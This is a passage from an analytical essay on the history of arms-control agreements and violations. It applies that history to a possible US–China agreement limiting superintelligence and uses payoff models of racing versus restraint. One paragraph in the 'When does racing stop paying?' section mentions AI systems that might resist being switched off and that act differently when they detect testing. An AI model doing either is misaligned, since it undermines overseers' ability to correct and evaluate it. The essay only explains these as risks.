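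Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates the argument with an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to a government. The gamble is then worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), while an equal split would guarantee each 5,000.

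The benefit of a deal shrinks as one side becomes more confident of winning. On these assumptions, a government whose chance of winning is p will accept any guaranteed amount above 10,000^p units. At 90% that threshold is about 3,980 units, so the government would still accept half. Above about 92% it would want more than half. At 99% it would want more than 9,120 units, leaving the two sides little to gain from a deal.

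The result depends heavily on how much a government prefers a secure outcome. If it valued 10,000 units exactly twice as much as 5,000, the even gamble would be worth slightly more than the equal split. The philosopher Nick Bostrom touches on this in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on collaboration, explains that sharing should be fairly easy because people gain less from each addition to their wealth as they get richer. But that could change if a future technology gave them much better things to buy, such as extra years of life.

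Bostrom also recommends starting to collaborate while nobody knows who will benefit most, but governments will not yet think the project important. For this early stage, he suggests promoting a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Such a principle is easy to accept early partly because it does not yet require anyone to give up much.

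Some people had argued that attempts to slow the development of generally intelligent software would fail, as attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how the two cases differ. Shulman and Armstrong later concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would also find it harder. If a lead of a few months could leave rivals many generations of technology behind, a state would have much to gain from a secure share, but also from cheating.

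A related argument is that rivals may be safer not knowing each other's progress. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams that can finish sooner by neglecting safety. They compare teams that know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's, and find that more information can increase the danger. A team has more reason to cut back slightly on safety if it knows that doing so could win the race.

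### What if both sides expect to win?

Forethought's example requires the two governments to agree on the odds. If each instead thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division can satisfy both. The governments must be very confident for a deal to fail this way, but only because of how the example assumes they value resources. If they valued resources in direct proportion to the amount, a deal would fail even if each put its chances at 51%.

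Uncertainty can also make governments fearful. In late 1949, uncertainty about the hydrogen bomb was about as great as it could be, and fear of falling behind still made Truman go ahead. The ban on claiming the Moon fits Young's theory much better, because neither superpower had to worry that the other would claim the Moon in secret. Uncertainty about who will win probably helps only when a country is also confident that it would notice a breakout in time.

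Even if rival powers sign early, they will later learn which of them is likely to win. Forethought acknowledges that a power confident of taking nearly everything would have a strong reason to break its promise, and that a decisive advantage would protect it from sanctions. One alternative is a shorter agreement. Forethought suggests that the Antarctic Treaty may have been possible only because it allowed for a review after 30 years, when the parties would know more about the continent's resources. But a power that has pulled ahead by the time of the review can demand better terms, and if both sides know the date, they may race to be ahead by then.

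### Political upheaval as an opportunity

Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty about a rival's intentions can also lead to agreement. She says agreements are more likely when there is "domestic political volatility", meaning changes in a country's politics that might alter its foreign policy, such as a new leader, a new cabinet or serious public unrest. These changes can have this effect even when nobody knows whether the new government will be easier to deal with than the old one.

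Political volatility can lead rivals to an agreement in two ways. Some rivals expect each other to show restraint, so they have seen no need for a treaty. When politics in one country becomes unsettled, the other wants a written agreement with light checks, such as regular reports. Vaynman calls this hedging. Other rivals expect each other to cheat, so they have signed nothing. Upheaval gives them a reason to think the other side might now keep its word, so they take a chance on an agreement, but only with intrusive inspection. Vaynman calls this risking.

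The payoffs in Gan's version of the prisoner's dilemma show how risking cooperation could work. If a country thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival will keep an agreement, complying is worth 0.1 × 2.5 (mutual restraint) + 0.9 × 0.6 (pausing alone) = 0.79, less than the 1.0 from a mutual race. At 50%, complying is worth 1.55, so the gamble is worthwhile even though the rival is as likely to cheat as not. Inspection makes the gamble safer, because a country that discovers cheating quickly can start racing again before it has lost much.

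Vaynman's main example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. That September, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and so how much verification to demand. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections. The two leaders signed the treaty in December, and Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped bring about the agreement.

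The older cases give Vaynman's theory mixed support. Harding had been president for only eight months when the Washington conference opened, and Nixon was new to office when SALT began. But Truman was also fairly new to office in 1946, and nobody took advantage of Stalin's death in 1953 to propose a halt to hydrogen bomb tests. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both in power throughout the negotiations on orbital weapons. Vaynman claims only that volatility makes agreement more likely on average, so a few exceptions do not refute her. Political change can also end an agreement, as it did in Japan in the 1930s and in Washington in 2001.

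### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray thought that countries could agree to arms control only when they did not need it. They need it when they might fight each other, but the hostility that makes war possible also prevents them from agreeing on anything important. Once relations improve, they can agree easily, but the agreement matters much less.

Michaela Dodge argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) that hostile states use negotiations to restrain the American weapons that trouble them most, and ignore their own obligations when these become inconvenient. She points out that the Soviet Union greatly increased its nuclear warheads after the 1972 agreements, although American officials had expected the limits on missile defence to slow the build-up. When the United States left the treaty that set those limits 30 years later, Russia signed a new agreement to reduce its nuclear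 forces.

These examples show that limiting missile defence was not enough to stop an offensive build-up. But the 1972 agreements did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States had been the first to deploy missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). Dodge also wrongly says that the missile defence treaty prohibited American research.

Schelling's generation argued that enemies can agree without becoming friends, because they share a fear of war. The timing of some agreements partly supports this. The superpowers promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and they limited missile defences while the United States was still fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. In Vaynman's account, both governments also signed the 1987 treaty while doubting each other's intentions. Her catalogue of about 225 arms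 control agreements since 1713 shows that such cooperation is uncommon, though slightly more frequent than war between states.

Gray could reply that relations were already improving in 1963, 1972 and 1987. That may be true, but if every agreement counts as proof that relations were too good to need one, no evidence could count against the paradox. His argument is more convincing as a claim about the weapons, because rivals do seem to find it easier to give up those they do not much want, as Lamberth and Scharre also conclude. Such agreements can still be useful. The ban on orbital weapons, for example, headed off a race driven by fear.

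### How the cases compare

The scores below are rough judgments about the situation at the time of each decision, mostly from the American side.

| Condition | Orbital weapons | Atomic control | Hydrogen bomb | MIRVs | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value was low or unclear | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Neither side knew who would win | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
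| Leader expected its lead to shrink | No clear lead | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limit would have kept the ranking | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Compliance was visible from outside | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Cost of the race hurt at home | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Both sides feared the same disaster | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| **Outcome** | Agreed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Agreed |

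Low or unclear military value separates the two agreements from the three failures most clearly, followed by fear of a shared disaster. The hydrogen bomb scores "no" on low or unclear value because officials doubted whether they could build one, not whether it would matter. It is also the most awkward case, because two other conditions were met and Washington still never proposed a test ban. Compliance would have been visible from outside, and a ban would have preserved the American lead in atomic bombs.

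Five cases cannot prove much about seven conditions, which can combine in 128 ways even if each is scored only yes or no. Anyone scoring the cases now also knows how they ended, and may see a shared fear more readily where there was a treaty. The cases are also not independent. The Baruch Plan made American officials less willing to consider a simple test ban for the hydrogen bomb, and the same SALT negotiators dealt with both MIRVs and missile defence. Vaynman's catalogue is a much larger sample, but it includes agreements that victors imposed on a defeated enemy, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

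Low military value cannot be essential, because in 1922 the powers agreed to limit battleships, the most important warships of their time. The five governments shared no fear of a single disaster comparable to the superpowers' later fear of nuclear war. Like the other two agreements, the battleship treaty did not put the leader behind its rivals, and outsiders could see at least the most important violations. A leader may well insist on both conditions, though the hydrogen bomb suggests that it can still refuse an agreement that meets them.

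## What happened when states broke arms-control agreements?

Even a state that can monitor its rival from outside must decide how to respond if the rival cheats. The Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing in 1961, ran a huge biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and built a radar prohibited by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia later tested a type of missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

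An agreement can also end without cheating. A country may withdraw legally, as the United States did from the missile defence treaty in 2002, or the agreement may expire, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons did in February 2026. Unlike secret cheating, withdrawal and expiry usually give the other side some warning.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

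In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to start one. The timing infuriated Eisenhower, but he came round to the idea, as McDonnell (2023) recounts in *Working with the Adversary*. First he had extra tests added to that summer's series so that the laboratories would have data to work on. The moratorium was due to begin on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November, and Eisenhower let it pass.

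The two sides meant to use the pause to negotiate a permanent ban. Verification looked manageable at first because American scientists thought they could detect underground explosions as small as about five kilotons. By January 1959, their latest tests had led them to raise that minimum to 20 kilotons, more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Washington therefore wanted more monitoring stations and inspections on Soviet territory. When he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year.

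Fear of secret tests was undermining the moratorium on nuclear tests, although nobody had detected one. American intelligence judged in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not tested, because being caught would have done it too much political damage. A month later Robert Komer, a White House official, wrote that the best military argument for new American tests was the growing risk of secret Soviet ones. The United States had itself broken at least the spirit of the moratorium with experiments that Eisenhower approved for January 1960, which had nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT.

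The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploding a bomb two days later. It must have been preparing for months, because it carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including a 50-megaton explosion that is still the largest ever. The United States began testing underground on 15 September, but it had prepared those tests hastily and they produced little useful data. It did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, in the series that included Starfish Prime.

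The Soviet Union had broken its promise not to test as long as the United States and Britain did not, but no treaty prohibited the tests. Eisenhower had let the formal American commitment lapse at the end of 1959, saying the United States was free to test but would hold off for now. Moscow could at least point out that France, an American ally, had been testing since 1960.

The Soviet Union probably learned more than the United States that autumn, but what it gained was far from a decisive advantage, because the United States had many times more nuclear weapons. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The treaty he signed the next year avoided this problem by excluding underground tests, which outsiders could not reliably detect.

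### Iklé's question

In January 1961, while the nuclear-test moratorium still held, *Foreign Affairs* published "After Detection—What?" by Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND. Iklé had worked out the argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). Negotiators were focused on detecting violations, and he thought they were neglecting what would happen next. A government tempted to cheat may not mind being caught if it expects to dissuade the other side from responding, evade the response, or endure it.

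*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's view of the possible responses to a violation. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because its "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions might deter a cautious government but not an adventurous one, and would not last without military measures behind them.

Some military responses to a violation only restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement. If the cheater expects nothing worse, Iklé wrote, its reasoning is "heads you lose, tails we're even". In Gan's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cheater that succeeds gets a breakout, and one that is caught goes back to a mutual race. The caught cheater loses the benefits of mutual restraint, so a government that valued the agreement would still have a reason to comply, but one that had signed only to slow its rival down would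 have little to lose.

Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to go further and leave the cheater worse off than if it had never signed. The injured country would have to make what he called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and accepting the risks of a faster arms race.

Several things make it hard for democracies to respond to violations. The public has to pay for the response, so it has to believe the evidence, and Iklé thought it would do so only if the evidence seemed authoritative and impartial. Intelligence agencies often cannot publish their best evidence without revealing how they got it. A government may also care more about its other plans with the cheater than about punishing a past violation. Keith Payne, in the foreword to Dodge's study, adds that officials who have publicly praised a treaty are slow to admit that it is failing.

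A false or weak accusation makes the next one harder to believe. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan's administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Many American allies were unconvinced, and Roberts writes that some concluded they could not trust Washington with evidence.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

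Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large programme around new biotechnologies, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The expansion was under way when Soviet diplomats signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the result by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

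Five military laboratories worked on the weapons. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes nearly 50 research institutes and factories that also worked on them but officially belonged to the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug company called Biopreparat. Satellites were little use in detecting this work because a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes anthrax.

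The first strong hint that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the next year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but it had no proof of a weapons program as large as the real one.

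Proof that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came from a defector. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. By then the violations had gone on for more than 14 years, since the convention took effect. A second senior official, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992.

The American and British governments then raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they did not want to weaken him or endanger the other treaties they were negotiating. Iklé had predicted this kind of behaviour. Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992, and Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to end it and allow visits. The visits stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

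The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from the programme. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, and they could not have stopped the United States from firing its missiles in return. But the West owed its safety to its nuclear weapons. For most of those 14 years it did not know how large the programme was, so it could hardly have planned a response.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 missile defence treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors, and it would take five to seven years to build, much longer than the interceptors. American planners therefore expected to see these radars before any other part of a banned nationwide missile defence.

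In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) dates the Soviet decision to build it to 1979 and the start of construction to 1981 or 1982. The receiver building was to be 270 feet tall, too large to hide, yet the United States took at least a year to notice it. Analysts may have had no reason to look there.

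The Soviet government said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites, and hardly anyone believed it. Former Soviet officials have since said that the government needed to close a gap in its early-warning network, and that the legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, lay on permafrost and would have been slow and expensive to build on. By their account, the government knew that building at Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty, but expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat the violation as a technicality.

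Some Pentagon officials suspected that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the ABM Treaty, was part of preparations for a national missile defence. A secret CIA report of June 1986 supported the view that it was for early warning, as Hoffman (2010) notes in *The Glasnost tours*. Hoffman also published a Soviet memo from that December in which Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, acknowledged the violation to his superiors. Moscow publicly denied it for almost three more years.

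The United States insisted throughout that the Soviet Union tear the radar down. Gorbachev offered to stop work on it if the United States stopped modernising radars in Greenland and Britain. He let members of Congress photograph the site in 1987, and a year later he proposed turning it into an international space centre. In September 1989 he agreed unconditionally to tear it down. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The radar had never operated, and in 1992 Russia asked to convert what was left into a furniture factory.

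The United States kept pressing the Soviet Union to comply but did little to enforce its demands. In May 1986 Reagan ended his policy of observing an unratified treaty on offensive missiles, in response to Soviet violations in general. Koch and colleagues found no American measure aimed specifically at the radar. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with old agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with the radar still standing.

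Soviet planners correctly expected the United States to detect the radar, but they did not expect it to object as strongly as it did. Even so, the outcome probably owed as much to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and lower military spending, as to anything Washington did, and a leader who cared more about the radar could have finished it.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and inspections continued until 2001. Koch and colleagues point out that ten more years of inspections seemed ample at the time, but the ban was permanent.

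Russia began developing a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had hidden the missile's range. The treaty let both countries test sea-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at shorter distances. Each test looked legal by itself, but the two kinds of test together let Russia develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty prohibited.

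The tests began in about 2008. American officials had concerns by about 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. Russia denied the accusation. It later said that the missile's range was just under the limit, and that American missile defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty because they could also fire cruise missiles. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the new missile.

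The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left in August, as the treaty allowed. It withdrew openly, whereas Russia had cheated in secret, but the effect on the treaty was the same. Russia's 9M729 missile was one motive for leaving. Another was China, which had never signed the treaty and had built a large force of the kind of missiles it banned. Some American officials wanted to match that force. The Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended.

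Russia's gain was limited. The missile put more of Europe within range of launchers that are easy to move and hide, but Russian ships and aircraft could already hit the same targets with similar weapons.

### How New START expired

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, and in 2021 the two countries extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding cap for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported.

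Inspections under the New START treaty halted in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over Western support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending the data the treaty required. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits, but the United States had to check this mostly by satellite and other national technical means, without inspectors to count the warheads on each missile.

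In 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did too, but Donald Trump, who wanted a new treaty that included China, never committed to it. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that extending New START would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legal, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, and China may have 1,000 by 2030.

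No limits have replaced those in New START. When it expired, there were reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Talks on a successor had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

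On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and did not mention negotiations to cut their arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted.

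The expiry of New START was not a violation, and the American and Russian governments had known the date for five years. Expiry can still be dangerous if each side starts building more weapons because it assumes the other will.

### How much time did the injured side have?

| Case | Breach began | Other side found out | How | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | September 1961 | August 1961 | Soviet announcement | American tests after two weeks |
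| Biological weapons | March 1975 | October 1989 | Defector | Russian admission after about three years |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | Satellite | Soviet admission after six years |
| Intermediate-range missile | About 2008 | About 2011 | Intelligence | American withdrawal after eight years |

Many arms controllers would call this record not too bad. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification is good enough if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to deny the cheater any benefit. Officials had applied the same reasoning to bombs in orbit in 1966. Antonia Handler Chayes, writing after the attacks of September 2001, judges in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that Cold War verification provided some limited deterrence and reassurance. Roberts points out that the United States joined more than 30 arms control agreements in the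 40 years after Iklé's essay, which it would be unlikely to have done if cheating had ruined the earlier ones.

The radar fits this view well, and the missile fairly well. The biological programme does not, because the United States noticed it too late and was safe for other reasons. There may also be violations that nobody has found, which any such list would omit.

Germany between the world wars is stronger evidence against the optimists. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or an air force. Britain and France knew about many of the violations in the 1920s, but they often disagreed about what to do, and by 1927, according to Koch and colleagues, they were tired of enforcing the treaty. Hitler rearmed openly from 1935. By then the two countries had had more than a decade to respond, yet Germany still built an army that conquered France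 in six weeks. Versailles was imposed on a defeated country, so it is a poor guide to bargains between equals, but it does support Iklé, because it shows that time to respond helps little if governments will not use it.

In the four later cases, states had time to respond mainly because of the weapons involved. A giant radar takes years to build, and a missile takes years of flight tests. Each side also had thousands of nuclear warheads, so neither could win by cheating a little, or even, with biological weapons, by cheating a lot. The injured side could therefore respond slowly, and it did. The disputes over the radar and the missile both took much longer to settle than the violations took to discover.

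A government facing a breakout that could succeed within months would have no time for a six-year argument, but it could respond faster if it had decided what to do beforehand. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the parties to an AI agreement settle in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. The United States had made no such plan for the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. In the autumn of 1988, five years after a satellite found the radar, the Pentagon was still finishing a study of "appropriate and proportionate responses", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

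## Do those conditions hold in a race to superintelligence?

Low military value separated the successful agreements from the failures better than any other condition, and superintelligence does not meet that condition. Most people who think superintelligence is possible expect it to be enormously useful to whichever state has it. A limit would therefore need another basis, most likely fear of a shared disaster, because a country that builds superintelligence could lose control of it.

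### Is AI more like a bomb or a satellite?

AI has far more civilian value than the hydrogen bomb, so giving it up could mean going without benefits such as new medicines. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, describes other differences. Governments build nuclear weapons and guard them closely, while private companies lead the development of AI. An advanced system may be very expensive to build the first time, but much of AI is then fairly easy to copy or adapt. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore study the same systems and disagree about which country was ahead.

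| | Nuclear weapons | Weapons in orbit | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian value | Little, though reactors use similar materials | None, though rockets and satellites have a lot | Potentially enormous |
| Who builds it | Governments | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| What a copy requires | Uranium or plutonium | Large rockets | The software and enough chips |
| What outsiders can see | Silos, missiles and tests | Launches and satellites, but not their contents | Large data centres, but not what they are running |
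| What one hidden violation could achieve | Little against a large arsenal | Little in 1967 | Possibly a decisive advantage |
| Main danger to the builder | Retaliation | Retaliation | Loss of control |

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe argue, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where the transparency–security trade-off is especially severe. Outsiders cannot tell military AI from civilian AI, and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector of AI systems might therefore learn a lot about a country's tanks and aircraft, whereas an inspector at a nuclear reactor learns little about them.

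Governments can sometimes make a technology easier to inspect. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to similarly separate military AI from civilian AI, for example by running the two on different hardware. That could make AI-guided weapons easier to limit. It would do less about superintelligence, which could be dangerous regardless of who owned it or what they built it for.

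Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but they think a treaty on superintelligence alone could work. A project to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can detect, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it doesn't exist. They have the better argument, as long as superintelligence does need that much compute. They acknowledge that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, could remove the need for such large data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will be enough in the long run.

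### Few leaders and a narrow supply chain

An agreement could start with just the United States and China, because they are the only countries close to the front of the race. Vaynman and Volpe think two countries would not be enough, since the European Union and others also have significant capabilities. Both leading countries need advanced chips, a large share of which come from Taiwan. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that it is feasible to know where the best chips are because the industry is so concentrated.

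So far, control over chips has not given the United States control over Chinese AI. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American export restrictions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* says that within a year of tighter restrictions, China's SMIC was making chips for a Huawei phone, which the rules should have prevented. These examples show how hard it is for one country to deny chips to another. Under an agreement, each government would control the chips on its own territory, which should be easier if both want the agreement to last.

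Private ownership is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems. According to the Australian essay, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company had to disable them for everyone. A government that can do that can presumably make its companies obey a treaty. Companies may also have their own reasons to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, knowing that a disaster would end their future profits. But McNamara notes that strict rules might make the United States lose its lead, which makes governments reluctant to impose them.

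### A lead of a few months

The talks that produced the missile agreements of 1972 took two and a half years. China trails the United States in AI by three to nine months, so during talks that long, Chinese models would probably surpass the best American models from the first day long before the talks ended. Brundage writes that companies' decisions about developing and releasing AI already change the competitive balance within weeks or months.

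Speed also leaves less time to respond to a violation. The United States could argue for six years over the Krasnoyarsk radar because it had a nuclear deterrent, but that deterrent would not protect it against a rival with a decisive advantage.

Neither the United States nor China can be certain of winning, which ought to make an agreement easier. But Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying that the United States is ahead of everyone and will stay there. A freeze might suit Washington because it would keep the United States in first place, but Beijing would want something in return. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the signatories' incentives may depend heavily on the size of the gap between them when they sign.

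Cost is a weaker motive for limiting the race than it was with battleships, because AI companies can recover some of their spending from customers. Voters may object to the danger instead. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding.

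### When does racing stop paying?

AI may harm its own builder because nobody yet knows how to give it goals reliably. Developers reward a system for behaviour they like, but systems with many different goals can behave the same way in training and very differently later. More power would help with almost any goal, so a superintelligent system with the wrong goal might resist attempts to switch it off. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes then act differently.

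Suppose that two countries have agreed to hold back, and that each values this mutual restraint at C. One of them considers racing anyway. If it keeps control of what it builds, it wins outright, which it values at W. With probability p it loses control, and the disaster is worth −D to both countries. Racing is then worth (1 − p) × W − p × D on average. That is more than C only if

p < (W − C) / (W + D).

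If C is 6, W is 10 and D is 100, the threshold is 4/110, or about 3.6%. A government that puts the risk above this should not race against a rival that is holding back, even if it is sure of getting away with it. The threshold depends on all three values. If the disaster were only as bad as victory is good (D = 10), it would rise to 20%. If D stayed at 100 but victory were worth 7 instead of 10, it would fall to 0.9%.

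The risk also changes what kind of game the two countries are playing. The table assumes that losing the race without a disaster is worth 0, that two racing countries have equal chances of winning, and that the risk is the same whether one or both race.

| Result for one country | Disaster risk of 2% | Disaster risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 7.8 | −1 |
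| Both race | 2.9 | −5.5 |
| It holds back, its rival races | −2 | −10 |

At 2% this is a prisoner's dilemma, since each country does better by racing whatever the other does. At 10%, a country does better by holding back if its rival does (6 against −1), but still does better by racing if its rival races (−5.5 against −10). Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is the same thing as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Both countries can hold back indefinitely without either wanting to cheat, but if they distrust each other they can also end up in a race that neither wants. (The payoff table that Katzke and Futerman print seems to have two numbers the wrong way round, because it makes holding back the better choice even against a rival that races.)

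Holding back requires only moderate trust. At a 10% risk, a country in this example should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 39% chance that its rival will too. At a 5% risk, the chance must be at least 76%. Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to conclude that even verification that is far from perfect could support an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) drops the assumption that cheating guarantees victory. If victory is worth up to 1.5 times as much as cooperation and the risk of catastrophe is about 10%, a government would need about a 75% chance of winning before cheating seemed rational.

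These results depend on how bad losing the race would be. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. If losing to a rival were as bad as the disaster itself, the confidence needed at a 10% risk would rise from 39% to 88%. Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that thinks this way. It builds superintelligence because it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it does and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise.

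The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the first atomic test. Asked about the chance that it would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

### If the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of disaster stops deterring countries once a race has begun. If a rival is going to build the system anyway, a country faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it races, so only the difference between winning and losing affects its choice. In the table, racing is the better reply to a racing rival when the risk of disaster is 2% or 10%, and it would be at 50%. Tan expects that even a serious accident would not slow the competitors, because the prize would remain. He suggests making the developer pay for disasters or making the winner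 share the prize.

Tan assumes the risk stays the same when a second country joins, which seems unlikely. Two racing countries would each have less time for safety work, and either could lose control. In the example, if the second country's entry raised the risk from 10% to more than about 14%, that country would do better to stay out, even though its rival was racing. Roussel and colleagues also find that when states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each one pauses whatever the other does. Tan is still right that fear of catastrophe deters countries more before a race than during one, which favours an early agreement.

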